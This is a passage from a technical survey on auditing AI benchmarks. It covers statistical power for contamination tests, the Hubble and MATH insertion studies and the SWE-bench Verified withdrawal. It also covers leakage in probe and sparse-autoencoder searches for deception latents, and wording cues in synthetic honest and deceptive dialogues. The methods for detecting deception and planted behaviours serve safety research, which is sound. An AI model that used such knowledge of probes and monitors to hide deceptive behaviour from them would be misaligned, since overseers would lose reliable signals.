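Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to continue passages from the suspect dataset and uses the continuations in place of real unseen text. With only 2,000 documents per set, a text-only classifier could tell real continuations from generated ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. After the generator had trained on nearly the whole corpus, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Most benchmarks contain too little text to train such a generator.

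The third method, CoDeC, places another item from the same dataset before the one being tested. This extra item usually makes a model more confident if it hasn't trained on the dataset, so CoDeC counts how often the model becomes less confident instead. It flagged all 32 Pile sets as training data, but only 16 were. CoDeC gave higher scores to broad sources that a model had trained on than to benchmarks it hadn't, but it didn't distinguish a training set from a matching test set.

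The overall count also doesn't show how easy some cases were. In the OLMo 2 comparison, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of 18 cases and LLM Dataset Inference in 12. Only three of the 18 sets were in the training data, so an auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right in 15.

### How many items does an audit need?

Some of these errors came from mismatched texts, but an audit can also fail because it has too few items. Shihab and colleagues worked out how the number of items limits what an audit can detect. Suppose the model has seen a fraction α of a benchmark's items. Let P₀ be the distribution of some score, such as loss, for unseen items, and P₁ the distribution for seen items. The score of a randomly chosen benchmark item then follows the mixture

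Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

If α is zero, Q is the same as P₀. The auditor's task is to tell Q from P₀ using m items.

Whether detection is possible depends on how much P₁, the distribution of scores for seen items, differs from P₀, the distribution for unseen items. For any score, let r be its probability under P₁ divided by its probability under P₀. Shihab and colleagues define ρ² as the average of (r − 1)² over unseen items. If the two distributions are identical, r is always 1 and ρ is zero, so no number of items makes detection possible. Otherwise, detectability depends roughly on the product α·ρ·√m, where α is the fraction of items that were seen and m is the number of items tested. The square root appears because averaging four times as many scores only halves the random error. Detecting a fraction half as large therefore requires four times as many items.

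The power of an audit is its chance of detecting contamination that is really there. For any test with a false-alarm rate of 5%,

power ≤ 0.05 + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and the team's 100 test dialogues, the limit is about 0.32, so even the best possible test of these scores would miss the contamination at least two-thirds of the time.

An auditor can't measure ρ directly but can estimate a similar quantity for a particular score. Its efficacy is

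e = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen scores

Efficacy can never exceed ρ. If a fraction α of the items is familiar, the average score of the benchmark shifts by α·e standard deviations. The random error of an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is α·e·√m times the random error. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor raises the alarm when the observed shift exceeds 1.645 times the error. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true shift must be larger by another 0.84, which makes about 2.486 in total. Solving for m gives the planning formula

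m ≈ (2.486 / (α·e))²

Suppose the auditor wants to detect that a model has seen 10% of the items, using a score with an efficacy of 0.5. Then α·e = 0.05, and m ≈ (2.486/0.05)² ≈ 2,470 items. With the same score and only 100 dialogues, the team could expect to detect contamination only if the model had seen about half of them or more (α ≈ 0.5).

The formula assumes the auditor knows the average score of unseen items almost exactly. If that average comes from n₀ unseen items, the effective sample size for m benchmark items is 1/(1/m + 1/n₀), which is always less than n₀. To match 2,470 items in the example, an auditor would need about 4,940 of each. A reference set of 250 unseen items could never be enough, however large the benchmark. Near-duplicates also count as one item, so forty dialogues from one template may add little more than one.

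The kind of access matters too. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on a deliberately contaminated maths model that needed 50 to 100 problems when token probabilities were available, 200 to 500 when answers could only be marked right or wrong, and about 1,000 when they could only be checked for consistency. These figures are for one model, but they suggest that auditing a closed model takes many more test problems.

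### What happened when the formula was tested

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on cases with known answers. They split a collection of articles at random into two sets of 700, trained a small model further on four copies of one set, and kept the other set unseen. Of 12 such cases, 9 passed their validity checks, including the text-only check. For each of these nine, they used the formula to calculate how many items the audit would need to detect a seen fraction of 20% in 80% of runs, then ran the audit 200 times with that many items. The detection rate ranged from 1% to 74%, below the 80% target in all nine cases.

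The formula had called for only 14 to 72 items because the models had memorized the articles well, with high efficacies of 1.67 to 3.47. It assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which can be a poor approximation for so few items. Shihab and colleagues also used a stricter test than the formula assumes. They think these two problems explain most of the failures, but they didn't test them separately. In the case with a 1% success rate, the score that had worked best on the calibration data didn't work on the audit data.

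The approximation should be better at 2,470 items, although nobody has tested the formula at that size. In another experiment, it gave 208 to 371 items, which was within a factor of two of the number required. It is probably best to treat its result as a minimum when planning.

Shihab and colleagues instead use a simulation to choose how many items an audit needs. Their planner draws repeatedly from the actual scores of known seen and unseen items, runs the same statistical test that the audit will use, and finds the smallest number of items that reliably gives 80% power. It then checks that number on unused calibration data and raises it if necessary. In one of the nine cases, the planner gave no recommendation because the score had stopped working. In the other eight, it recommended 30 to 120 items, which gave 79% to 92% power. Its recommendations were typically about a third higher than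 necessary.

They also examined how the form of exposure affects detection. They trained a small model, Pythia-160m, on 200 items from the reading benchmark SQuAD, with four copies of each. They compared the exposed items with unexposed ones, and subtracted the gap found in a matching model that had trained on no SQuAD items. The results are averages over five runs, in standardised units:

| What the model trained on | Effect on the gap between exposed and unexposed items |
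|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased question with the same answer | 0.70 |
| The words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| The answer alone | −0.01 |

The comparison is inexact because only 138 items had acceptable paraphrases. Even so, training on the paraphrases left a clear trace, and an n-gram search might have missed those paraphrases. This is encouraging for audits of synthetic dialogues, which are more likely to resemble training text than to copy it. Training on answers alone did not cause the small gap seen afterward, since the matching model showed the same gap.

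### What "no evidence of contamination" can mean

A negative result may mean that the model never saw the items. It may also mean that the audit had too few items, that the score doesn't respond to the kind of exposure that occurred, or that differences between the two groups of text hid the effect. An audit report should therefore give the number of independent items, the efficacy of the score, the smallest fraction the audit could have detected, and the result of the text-only check.

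Zarzecki and colleagues found that LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training questions in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not in Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on those questions. The inference has some support, because the same test flagged the questions in all three OLMo 2 models known to have trained on them. But nobody has measured the test's power on Gemma 3, and it missed the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical benchmark, in all seven medical models.

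With a closed model, an outside auditor usually has no texts known to be in the training data, so the efficacy, e, is unknown. The auditor can list the smallest detectable fraction of contaminated items for several plausible values of e. For 500 items, this fraction is about 11% if e is 1.0 and 45% if e is 0.25. If e is 0.1, the audit would probably miss contamination even if all 500 items were contaminated.

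The team with latent 7,041 could also test directly for familiarity by checking whether, among the honest dialogues alone, the latent fires more strongly on those with a low loss. If so, it may be responding to familiar or predictable text. If not, familiarity becomes a less likely explanation for its score, even though the team still doesn't know what the model trained on.

### Hubble: known texts in known amounts

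To calibrate membership tests, researchers need models whose exposure to particular texts is known. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of such models, built by inserting texts during pretraining. Most of the planted behaviours described earlier were instead added to finished models.

The main set has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one trained on the same corpus with extra texts inserted, including book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, with fewer texts at the higher counts. The texts inserted zero times come from the same source as the others, so they make a good unseen set. Wei and colleagues also removed from the corpus 7,540 documents that matched the inserted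 texts and would have made the counts wrong.

For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four loss-based tests separated seen from unseen texts with these AUROCs:

| Copies in training | MMLU questions | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

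The tests are barely better than guessing for texts that appeared once in the training data, as is likely for a web page after the developer removes duplicates. Treating the scores as two bell curves of equal width gives a rough efficacy of 0.29 for MMLU questions seen once and 2.2 for those seen 16 times. By the planning formula, detecting that a model had seen 10% of a benchmark would then take about 7,600 items if it saw those questions once, and about 120 if it saw them 16 times.

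Weak traces can still affect benchmark scores. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The perturbed models mostly learned the particular questions, since they did little or no better than standard models on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and common sense, they even did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on new ones.

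The amount of other training text also matters, since the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same inserted texts less strongly than those trained on 100 billion. In a separate experiment with smaller models, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger memory than texts spread throughout. Chat training comes after pretraining, so a chat model may have memorized its chat-training conversations more strongly than the web pages it trained on earlier. An auditor should therefore be especially suspicious of test dialogues that resemble public chat datasets.

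### Copies of the MATH test

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted the whole test set of the MATH benchmark into training data, instead of individual texts. The test set has 5,000 problems from mathematics competitions, with worked solutions. The researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set, then prompted the models to write solutions.

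The scores hardly changed up to about 10 copies. They rose sharply at around 100 copies, which would be about 2% of the largest model's training text, and approached 100% at the highest copy counts.

The loss on the MATH solutions fell much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve L = E + A·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the amount of training computation, and E is the loss approached with unlimited computation. Without contamination, E was 3.594. With a single copy of the test set, almost all the models had a loss below this. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.035. If the curve holds far beyond the sizes they tested, one copy reduced the loss more than any amount of ordinary web text could.

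Corpus size may explain why this result differs from the weak results for single copies in Hubble. The largest MATH model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so a single copy was far less diluted than in a corpus of 500 billion. A copy of the test set also teaches the general style of competition solutions, which are probably rare in the web text. Learning that style would lower the loss even if the model remembered no particular problems. Inserting a different set of competition problems would show how large that effect is.

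When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%. They conclude that the gains came from memorised text, not mathematical ability. This is convincing for these models, but they were too small to solve MATH problems anyway; the uncontaminated model also scored almost zero. A larger model might learn something general from the worked solutions.

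Later training could weaken or even reverse the effect. When the researchers continued training on new web text, up to 16 times the usual amount, loss on MATH fell for lightly contaminated models and rose for heavily contaminated ones, apparently because they were forgetting the copies. Extra training stopped helping at 32 copies for the smallest model and at one copy for the model with 93 million parameters.

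Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems reduced test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference for those that had seen 10, and increased it for those that had seen more. A drop in test performance after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of earlier contamination, although many other things can cause it.

Another check is to compare a model's scores at different temperatures. At a temperature of 0, a model always writes its most likely next token, while at 1 it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on up to 10 copies, but cut the scores of those trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40. Random sampling easily disrupts recall of a memorised solution. Even if a model has a 99% chance of choosing each correct token, it has less than a 2% chance of reproducing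 a 400-token solution exactly. An auditor without access to token probabilities could use this check if the provider allows changes to the temperature.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with a human-written fix and tests to check new solutions. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of how well models write software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

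The problems come from public code repositories, which many model developers train on. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't specified in the problem description. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly when it was added to the software.

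OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the reference fix for each problem, and it could use up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. Another model rated the answers, and there was a further check for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

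Some examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 had to recall a change that stops a database query when the username is missing, but its prompt had already mentioned this, and a good programmer could have guessed the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, which is much harder to guess. It could have learned the comment from the repository without seeing the benchmark, but the source hardly matters for this purpose. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change and its line numbers when given little more than the problem's ID.

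This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how many of the 500 problems were affected or how many points the models gained. To estimate that, OpenAI could have run the same interrogation on recent problems the models couldn't have seen, taken from the same repositories.

Faulty problems, as well as contamination, led to the withdrawal. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. A model that had memorized the original fix could supply the name, but a correct solution written without it could fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

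OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its interrogation had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no complete copies of a fix. It later audited that benchmark's tasks too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The contamination check had not covered whether the tests marked correct answers as correct.

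## How do the splits in probe and feature studies leak?

The team studying latent 7,041 can't control what the chat model trained on, but it decides which of its 500 dialogues to use for selecting a latent and which for testing it. Researchers often split their data at random, which is safe if the items are independent. But generated dialogues usually come in families. Two may tell the same story with and without a lie, twenty may fill in one template, and several may feature the same person. A random split puts members of the same family in both sets, so the test partly measures whether a probe or latent recognises families from the selection set.

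Leakage raises the score when relatives tend to share a label, because recognising the family then gives the right answer. If relatives have opposite labels, recognising the family gives the wrong answer, and the score can fall below chance.

### Keeping families together

Splitting by group means labeling every item with its group, such as its template, and putting each whole group in one set. Suppose the team generates 500 dialogues from 25 templates, with ten pairs per template and a deceptive and an honest version in each pair. If it draws 100 test dialogues at random and uses the other 400 for selection, each test dialogue has about an 80% chance (400/499) of having its partner in the selection set, and nearly all will share a template with some selection dialogues. If the team instead reserves five whole templates for testing, the two sets stay the same size but share no pair or template.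 The team can record the template, pair and characters when it generates each dialogue, so it doesn't need near-duplicate detection to find these groups.

Families can overlap. If Dana appears in both a tenant template and a used-car template, those two templates have to stay on the same side of the split. A few recurring characters could link all 25 templates into a single group, leaving no way to split them. The designer of a controlled corpus can avoid this by giving each template its own characters.

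The right grouping also depends on the claim. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, built sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a fixed sentence frame, and wrote each sentence in two versions that differed in a marker, such as "man" or "woman". For cross-validation, they divided the data into folds, tested on each fold in turn, and kept everything from one context in the same fold. But they used only eight pairs of markers across all 340 contexts, so the same markers occurred in training and test sentences. The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, which may mean only that they recognised the marker words. To claim that a direction represents gender more generally, a researcher would also have to test on markers that were not in the training data.

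A test on only five templates gives an uncertain score, because related dialogues add little independent evidence. The team could rotate the templates so that each appears in one test set, but the scores would not be independent, because the training sets overlap. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, treating five reshuffles of the same data as separate experiments raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to at least 22%. They corrected for this by assuming a standard deviation 40% larger than the usual formula gives, but the rate was still 12% in a case where they sampled more sentences than they had and some occurred twice.

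### Pairs with opposite labels

NQ-Swap pairs each question and its supporting passage with a version in which the passage's answer is replaced by a wrong one, so the passage conflicts with what a model learned in training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained probes to detect this conflict from 852 activations of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A random split often put one version of an example in the training set and the other in the test set. With that split, the layer 8 probe's test accuracy was 0.244, about half of what guessing would give. It was 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept in the same set.

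A little algebra shows how leakage can lower a score. Let y be +1 for a conflict and −1 for no conflict, and suppose that a conflict shifts the activation by a small vector s in one direction and its absence shifts it equally far in the other. If a training row has activation h, its partner has

h′ = h − 2ys

and the opposite label, −y. Ignoring any constant offset, the probe's score is w·h, and training makes m = y(w·h) positive so that the row is on the correct side. The probe gets the partner right only if

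−y(w·h′) = 2(w·s) − m

is also positive. The accuracy of 0.56 with pairs kept together suggests that conflict is barely readable at layer 8, so w·s is probably small. The probe then gives most partners the label it learned for the training row, which is always wrong.

A score far below chance is easy to notice, but at a layer where the conflict is easier to read, the same leak might reduce a good score to a mediocre one without anyone suspecting the split. Yen therefore advises against using held-out accuracy from such a split to choose a layer. The leak may have affected that choice little in this case, since the leaky split selected layer 20, which also scored about 0.88 with pairs kept together.

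A search for latents can fail in the same way. If the selection set contains only the deceptive version of a story about rent, a latent that fires on any story about rent will look like a deception latent. It will then wrongly fire on the honest version in the test set.

### Questions about the same person

Each ScientistQA question requires a model to choose between two scientists based on clues. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model's answer was wrong. One method was a probe on the model's activations. Another, called perturbation, removed parts of the question and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed.

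The dataset has several questions about each person. In one subset, 1,077 questions fell into 335 groups, or about three per person. If a person has three questions and 20% of all questions go into the test set at random, a test question has about a 96% chance of having a relative in the training set. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions | Method | People kept apart | Random split |
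|---|---|---|---|
| All | Probe | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| All | Perturbation | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Only those where the model knows the facts | Probe | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Only those where the model knows the facts | Perturbation | 0.908 | 0.917 |

A model that has learned little about an obscure chemist may get most questions about her wrong. A probe that identifies her can then predict those errors without detecting anything about errors in general. The random split helped perturbation much less than it helped the probe. Across all questions, the two methods therefore perform almost equally with a random split, but perturbation does far better when no person appears in both the training and test sets.

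Tong and colleagues caution that the two columns also differ in how the methods were tested. The results with people kept apart come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests every question once, while the random results come from separate tests on 20% of the questions. This difference could explain some of the probe's gain of 0.182, but probably only a small part, because perturbation was tested in the same two ways and gained only 0.025. Cross-validation with random folds would give a cleaner comparison. The appendix that reports these results also gives slightly different figures for this kind of probe, 0.646 and 0.810, but the gap is nearly as large.

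### Identical activation vectors

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell their activations apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data that did not differ in honesty. A probe for dishonesty should not be able to tell these two copies apart, but the control probe did so with an AUROC close to 1.0.

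Zolfaghari traced this to duplicate activation vectors. Averaging the activations over short or formulaic answers sometimes produced two identical vectors, one in a training fold and the other in a test fold. If both have the same label, the probe can match the test vector to the one it trained on.

Comparing whole texts won't find every such duplicate. In a left-to-right model, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two dialogues with the same opening have the same activations until their words differ. A team that uses activations from before that point should check for duplicate vectors as well as duplicate texts.

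Zolfaghari put each cluster of duplicates in a single fold and repeated the control. The AUROC was still about 0.99 to 1.00 for all five models, so duplicates can't have been the main reason for the high score. Fine-tuning apparently leaves a detectable mark on activations whatever the data contain. This is a more serious problem than duplicates for a claim about dishonesty, because a probe may be detecting which copy of the model produced an activation rather than dishonesty. The direction of this mark overlapped little with the direction that separated the honest and dishonest copies, but Zolfaghari could not rule out that it contributed.

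Grouping by question also reduced the main probes' AUROC by only 0.0192 at most. Yet on reworded versions of held-out questions, the AUROC fell from almost 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59. The drop is hard to interpret because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and may have trained the models for this experiment with different settings. Still, a grouped split tests only for leakage within the families a researcher has thought of, and a probe that works on new questions may still fail when they are reworded.

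### Holding out each verb

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) trained probes to identify the right person in 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, holding out one sentence at a time for testing. But all eight German sentences of the "promised" type used the same verb, "versprach", so a probe could get these right by memorising the verb, even if the model did not represent who was supposed to leave.

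Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the test for each of the 32 verbs, holding out every sentence that contained that verb. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model, accuracy on "promised" sentences fell only from 0.986 to 0.972. For the six smaller models it fell to 0.50 or below, although three of them had scored above 0.90 in the original test. On "told" sentences, no model's accuracy fell by more than 0.111. Lu and colleagues conclude that the probes on the smaller models had mostly learned particular verbs, while Qwen3-14B encodes a more general relation.

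Some of the new scores are too low for memorised verbs to be the whole explanation. Llama-3.2-1B Instruct fell to 0.083, whereas a probe that knew nothing about a new verb should be right about half the time. Holding out "versprach" removes every German sentence in which John is the one to leave. The answer is Mary in all the remaining German sentences, so a probe that recognises German could learn to answer "Mary" and get all eight test sentences wrong. The test therefore also requires the probe to generalise across languages, as Lu and colleagues point out. This makes Qwen3-14B's result more impressive but the smaller models' failures harder to interpret. There are also only 24 "promised" sentences, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points.

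The team can avoid this problem by including both labels in every template, so that holding out a template doesn't leave a subject or style with only one label in the selection set.

### Picking a winner from 16,384 latents

Even a perfectly grouped split leaks if the team uses the test results to choose its latent. This selection leakage is severe with a large dictionary because many latents can score well by chance.

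Suppose the team has only 20 dialogues, ten deceptive and ten honest, and every latent fires or stays silent on each one as if by the flip of a coin. A latent matches a label if it fires on a deceptive dialogue or stays silent on an honest one. The chance that it matches at least 16 of the 20 labels is

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0059

where the five numbers count the ways to match exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 labels. With 16,384 latents, about 97 would match at least 16 labels, and about three would match 18 or more. Any of these would look like a promising deception latent.

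Unlike independent coin flips, many real latents rarely fire and some fire together, so there are fewer than 16,384 effective candidates. Using more dialogues also makes a high match by chance less likely. With 400 dialogues, the best of 16,384 coin-flip latents would match only about 60% of the labels.

The problem is much worse when the dialogues come in families. Suppose the 20 dialogues come from four templates with five dialogues each, two templates always deceptive and two always honest, and each latent responds in the same way to all five dialogues from a template. Each latent's match now depends on only four coin flips, so one latent in 16, or 1,024 altogether, would match all 20 labels. All 1,024 would also pass a test on new dialogues from the same templates, so the test would have to use new templates.

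Researchers also choose a layer, a token position, a threshold and an SAE, and each choice adds another chance of getting a good result by luck. Yen compared a probe with random directions at 21 layers and corrected for the number of layers. The probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew them.

### Separate data for selecting, naming and testing

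The remedy is to select the latent on one set of texts, name it using a second, and test it on a third. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects latents using only the training examples, ranking them by the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples. To evaluate a single latent, it uses the size of the latent's activation as the score and doesn't train a classifier on top.

The choice of SAE needs the same discipline. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) repeated its analysis with a second SAE for each model, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. For GPT-2, the SAE this rule selected left 73% of the variation in the activations unexplained, above the limit of 28%, so the study excluded it.

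Naming a latent can leak because a person who reads the test dialogues can fit the name to them. If latent 7,041 misses the lies about money, that person might call it "deception in personal relationships". A common benchmark, described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), therefore tests each latent's description on held-out texts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used different Wikipedia articles to rank latents, write descriptions and test those descriptions. They set aside about 500,000 tokens for each of the last two steps.

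The team could use 15 templates for selection, five for naming and five for testing. It should also choose one latent before the test. If it tested all 97 lucky latents from the coin-flip example on 20 new, independent dialogues, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one would again match 16 or more labels. A single latent chosen beforehand would have a 0.6% chance.

If there are too few templates for three sets, the team could use cross-validation and repeat the whole search for a latent in every fold. But different folds may select different latents, so the average score would measure the search procedure rather than latent 7,041.

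Using separate test data doesn't remove real differences between the groups that are unrelated to the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which core components kept their random starting values. When a probe could use only the single best latent, these SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones. The study attributes this to dictionary size, since some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. A latent that matched only through sampling noise would fail on new texts, but a random direction that happens to pick up a real difference between the two groups would still work.

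Yen's results suggest that such directions can be common. Yen had a model break biographies containing a false year into single claims, then compared 108 claims that restored the true year with 62 that copied the false one. If the two groups had not differed, 95% of random directions would have had AUROCs between about 0.41 and 0.59. At the last layer, the actual range was 0.09 to 0.91. The team should therefore also run its whole search on a random dictionary of the same size. If the best random latent scored 0.90 on the test dialogues, a score of 0.93 for latent 7,041 would be unimpressive.

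### Does it matter if the SAE trained on the test text?

Delisle and Tan also kept their evaluation articles out of their SAE training sample. This is a sensible precaution, especially for small training sets. They drew about 82 million activations from a pool of 5 million, so each activation came up about 16 times on average, giving the SAEs repeated chances to fit peculiarities of those texts. But they did not test whether overlap would have changed their results.

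The closest evidence comes from the auditing game, where agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained on other text. That result doesn't isolate the effect of training on the test items, because the second SAE's training text didn't cover the subject at all. An SAE probably needs some examples of deception to form a latent for it, and including those examples in its training data is not necessarily a leak.

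A direct experiment would train SAEs on the same general text plus 100 extra dialogues. Half of the SAEs would get the test dialogues, and the other half would get new dialogues from the same templates. If both groups produced equally good deception latents, exposure to the exact test items would not matter much. None of the studies described here ran this experiment, though others may have.

Each version would need several training runs, because with just one SAE of each kind, the team couldn't tell whether a difference came from the test dialogues or from the random seed. In five of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, only 47% to 63% of latents had a close match in an SAE trained with a different seed. Until there is better evidence, a team that trains its own SAE can leave the test dialogues out of the training data. If it uses a public SAE, it can write its test dialogues after the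 SAE's release.

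## Can synthetic text give the label away by its wording?

Even if the team has held out whole templates and found no text shared between its selection and test dialogues, latent 7,041 could still score well by responding to surface cues. These are properties of wording, length or format that predict the label even for a reader who doesn't follow the story. One model wrote all 500 dialogues, and when it writes a liar, it may use "honestly" or "trust me", or let the liar talk for longer. Such habits will appear in both sets.

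A single cue can go a long way. If it occurs in a share p of the deceptive dialogues and a share q of the honest ones, a latent that responds only to the cue has

AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

A latent for the word "honestly" would therefore score 0.75 if 60% of the deceptive dialogues and 10% of the honest ones contained it. If deceptive dialogues averaged 120 words and honest ones 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group, length alone would score about 0.76. A latent that picked up several cues could score higher.

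Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, found cues like these in SafeWebWorld, a benchmark of 34,000 records. In each record, a model must decide whether a web-browsing agent should carry out an action, ask the user first, or refuse. They kept all variants of a scenario in the same split, and their overlap audit found no exact or semantic duplicates across the training, development and test sets. Single words, templates and risk categories still helped to predict the right decision.

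Another test by Hu and colleagues suggests that training taught models to exploit such regularities. Their best system, which bases its decision on the scores of two models fine-tuned on SafeWebWorld, averaged 96% on the test set, counting each type of decision equally. They then gave it 30 sets of three matched records, with small differences in authorisation that make a different decision correct for each record. The system got all three right in only about 9% of the sets. The Llama model without fine-tuning scored 83% on the test set but got 73% of the matched sets right. Thirty sets is a small sample, but the difference is large, and a system that had learned to reason about authorisation should have done better on these sets than the model without fine-tuning.

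### A classifier that sees only the surface

An auditor can measure how much the wording gives away by training a classifier on wording alone. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 benchmarks in *Judging by the Cover*. Their classifier is a logistic regression with six inputs: the number of negations in an answer, whether the answer starts with one, its share of hedging words, its length, its average word length, and the variety of its vocabulary. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the classifier is not given the question.

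| Benchmark | AUROC from surface features | Main giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (correct and hallucinated answers) | 0.973 | Hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, correct ones 2.3 |
| MedHallu (medical answers) | 0.821 | Partly length, which alone gives 0.710 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.715 | Negation; without it the score drops to 0.592 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.509 | None found |

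A "hallucination feature" with an AUROC of 0.95 on HaluEval QA would perform worse than these six statistics. Reusing the data spreads the problem to other benchmarks. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the surface classifier scores 0.971 on those 10,000.

The TruthfulQA result is more debatable. The benchmark's questions concern popular misconceptions, and the correct reply to a misconception is often a denial, so some of the negation comes from the subject matter. The negation is still a problem for a claim about features, because a latent that tracks denial would look like one that tracks truth.

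PIQA's score of 0.509 shows only that these six features, computed from the answers alone, reveal almost nothing about the label. Individual words, or the question and answer together, might still reveal something. The team with latent 7,041 should also train a classifier on word counts, using the same split as for the latent. If word counts scored 0.90 on the 100 test dialogues, the latent's 0.93 would add little. A low score would be less informative, because 400 selection dialogues may be too few for a classifier with thousands of possible words to learn every cue.

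Namjoo and colleagues also developed a way to clean a benchmark by deleting the pairs that contribute most to the giveaway. For each pair they compute

score = Σ |β_f| · |gap_f|

where gap_f is the difference between the true and false answers on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is the classifier's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features whose gap points the same way as in the benchmark as a whole. They delete the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until its AUROC falls to 0.53 or below. Then they restore any deleted pair that doesn't push it back over the limit. TruthfulQA shrank from 790 pairs to 476, with an AUROC of 0.528.

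That low figure is no evidence that the cleaning worked, because the procedure repeats until the figure is low. It also doesn't reflect cues outside the six features. A better check is whether probes trained on the cleaned pairs behave differently on new text.

### Test items with misleading cues

For this check, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs of true and false answers with the usual wording cues reversed. The false answers open with a negation, hedge and run long, as TruthfulQA's true answers tend to, while the true answers are bare assertions. They then trained linear probes on the internal representations of nine models and measured how often each probe picked the true answer in a pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

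The probe on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time after training on the full TruthfulQA, so it must often have followed the cues. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%. Random sets of 476 pairs gave 24.2% on average, so the gain did not come from using fewer examples. Cleaning significantly improved five of the nine probes. It made no significant difference to any of them on another 131 pairs, for which the generator was told to write naturally and not to shape answers for or against these cues.

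The Llama probe improved after cleaning but still scored below 50%, so it was not a reliable truth detector. The probes were also mediocre on the naturally written pairs, mostly scoring between 60% and 70%. Only the misleading pairs showed how heavily the Llama probe depended on style, because its score on the natural pairs barely changed, from 63.4% with the full training set to 61.1% with the cleaned one.

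Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, ran a similar test on a more successful set of probes. The probes read a model's activations just before it answers a request and predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change anything in the outside world. The probes classify a request correctly only if all three predictions are right, so random guessing would have 12.5% accuracy.

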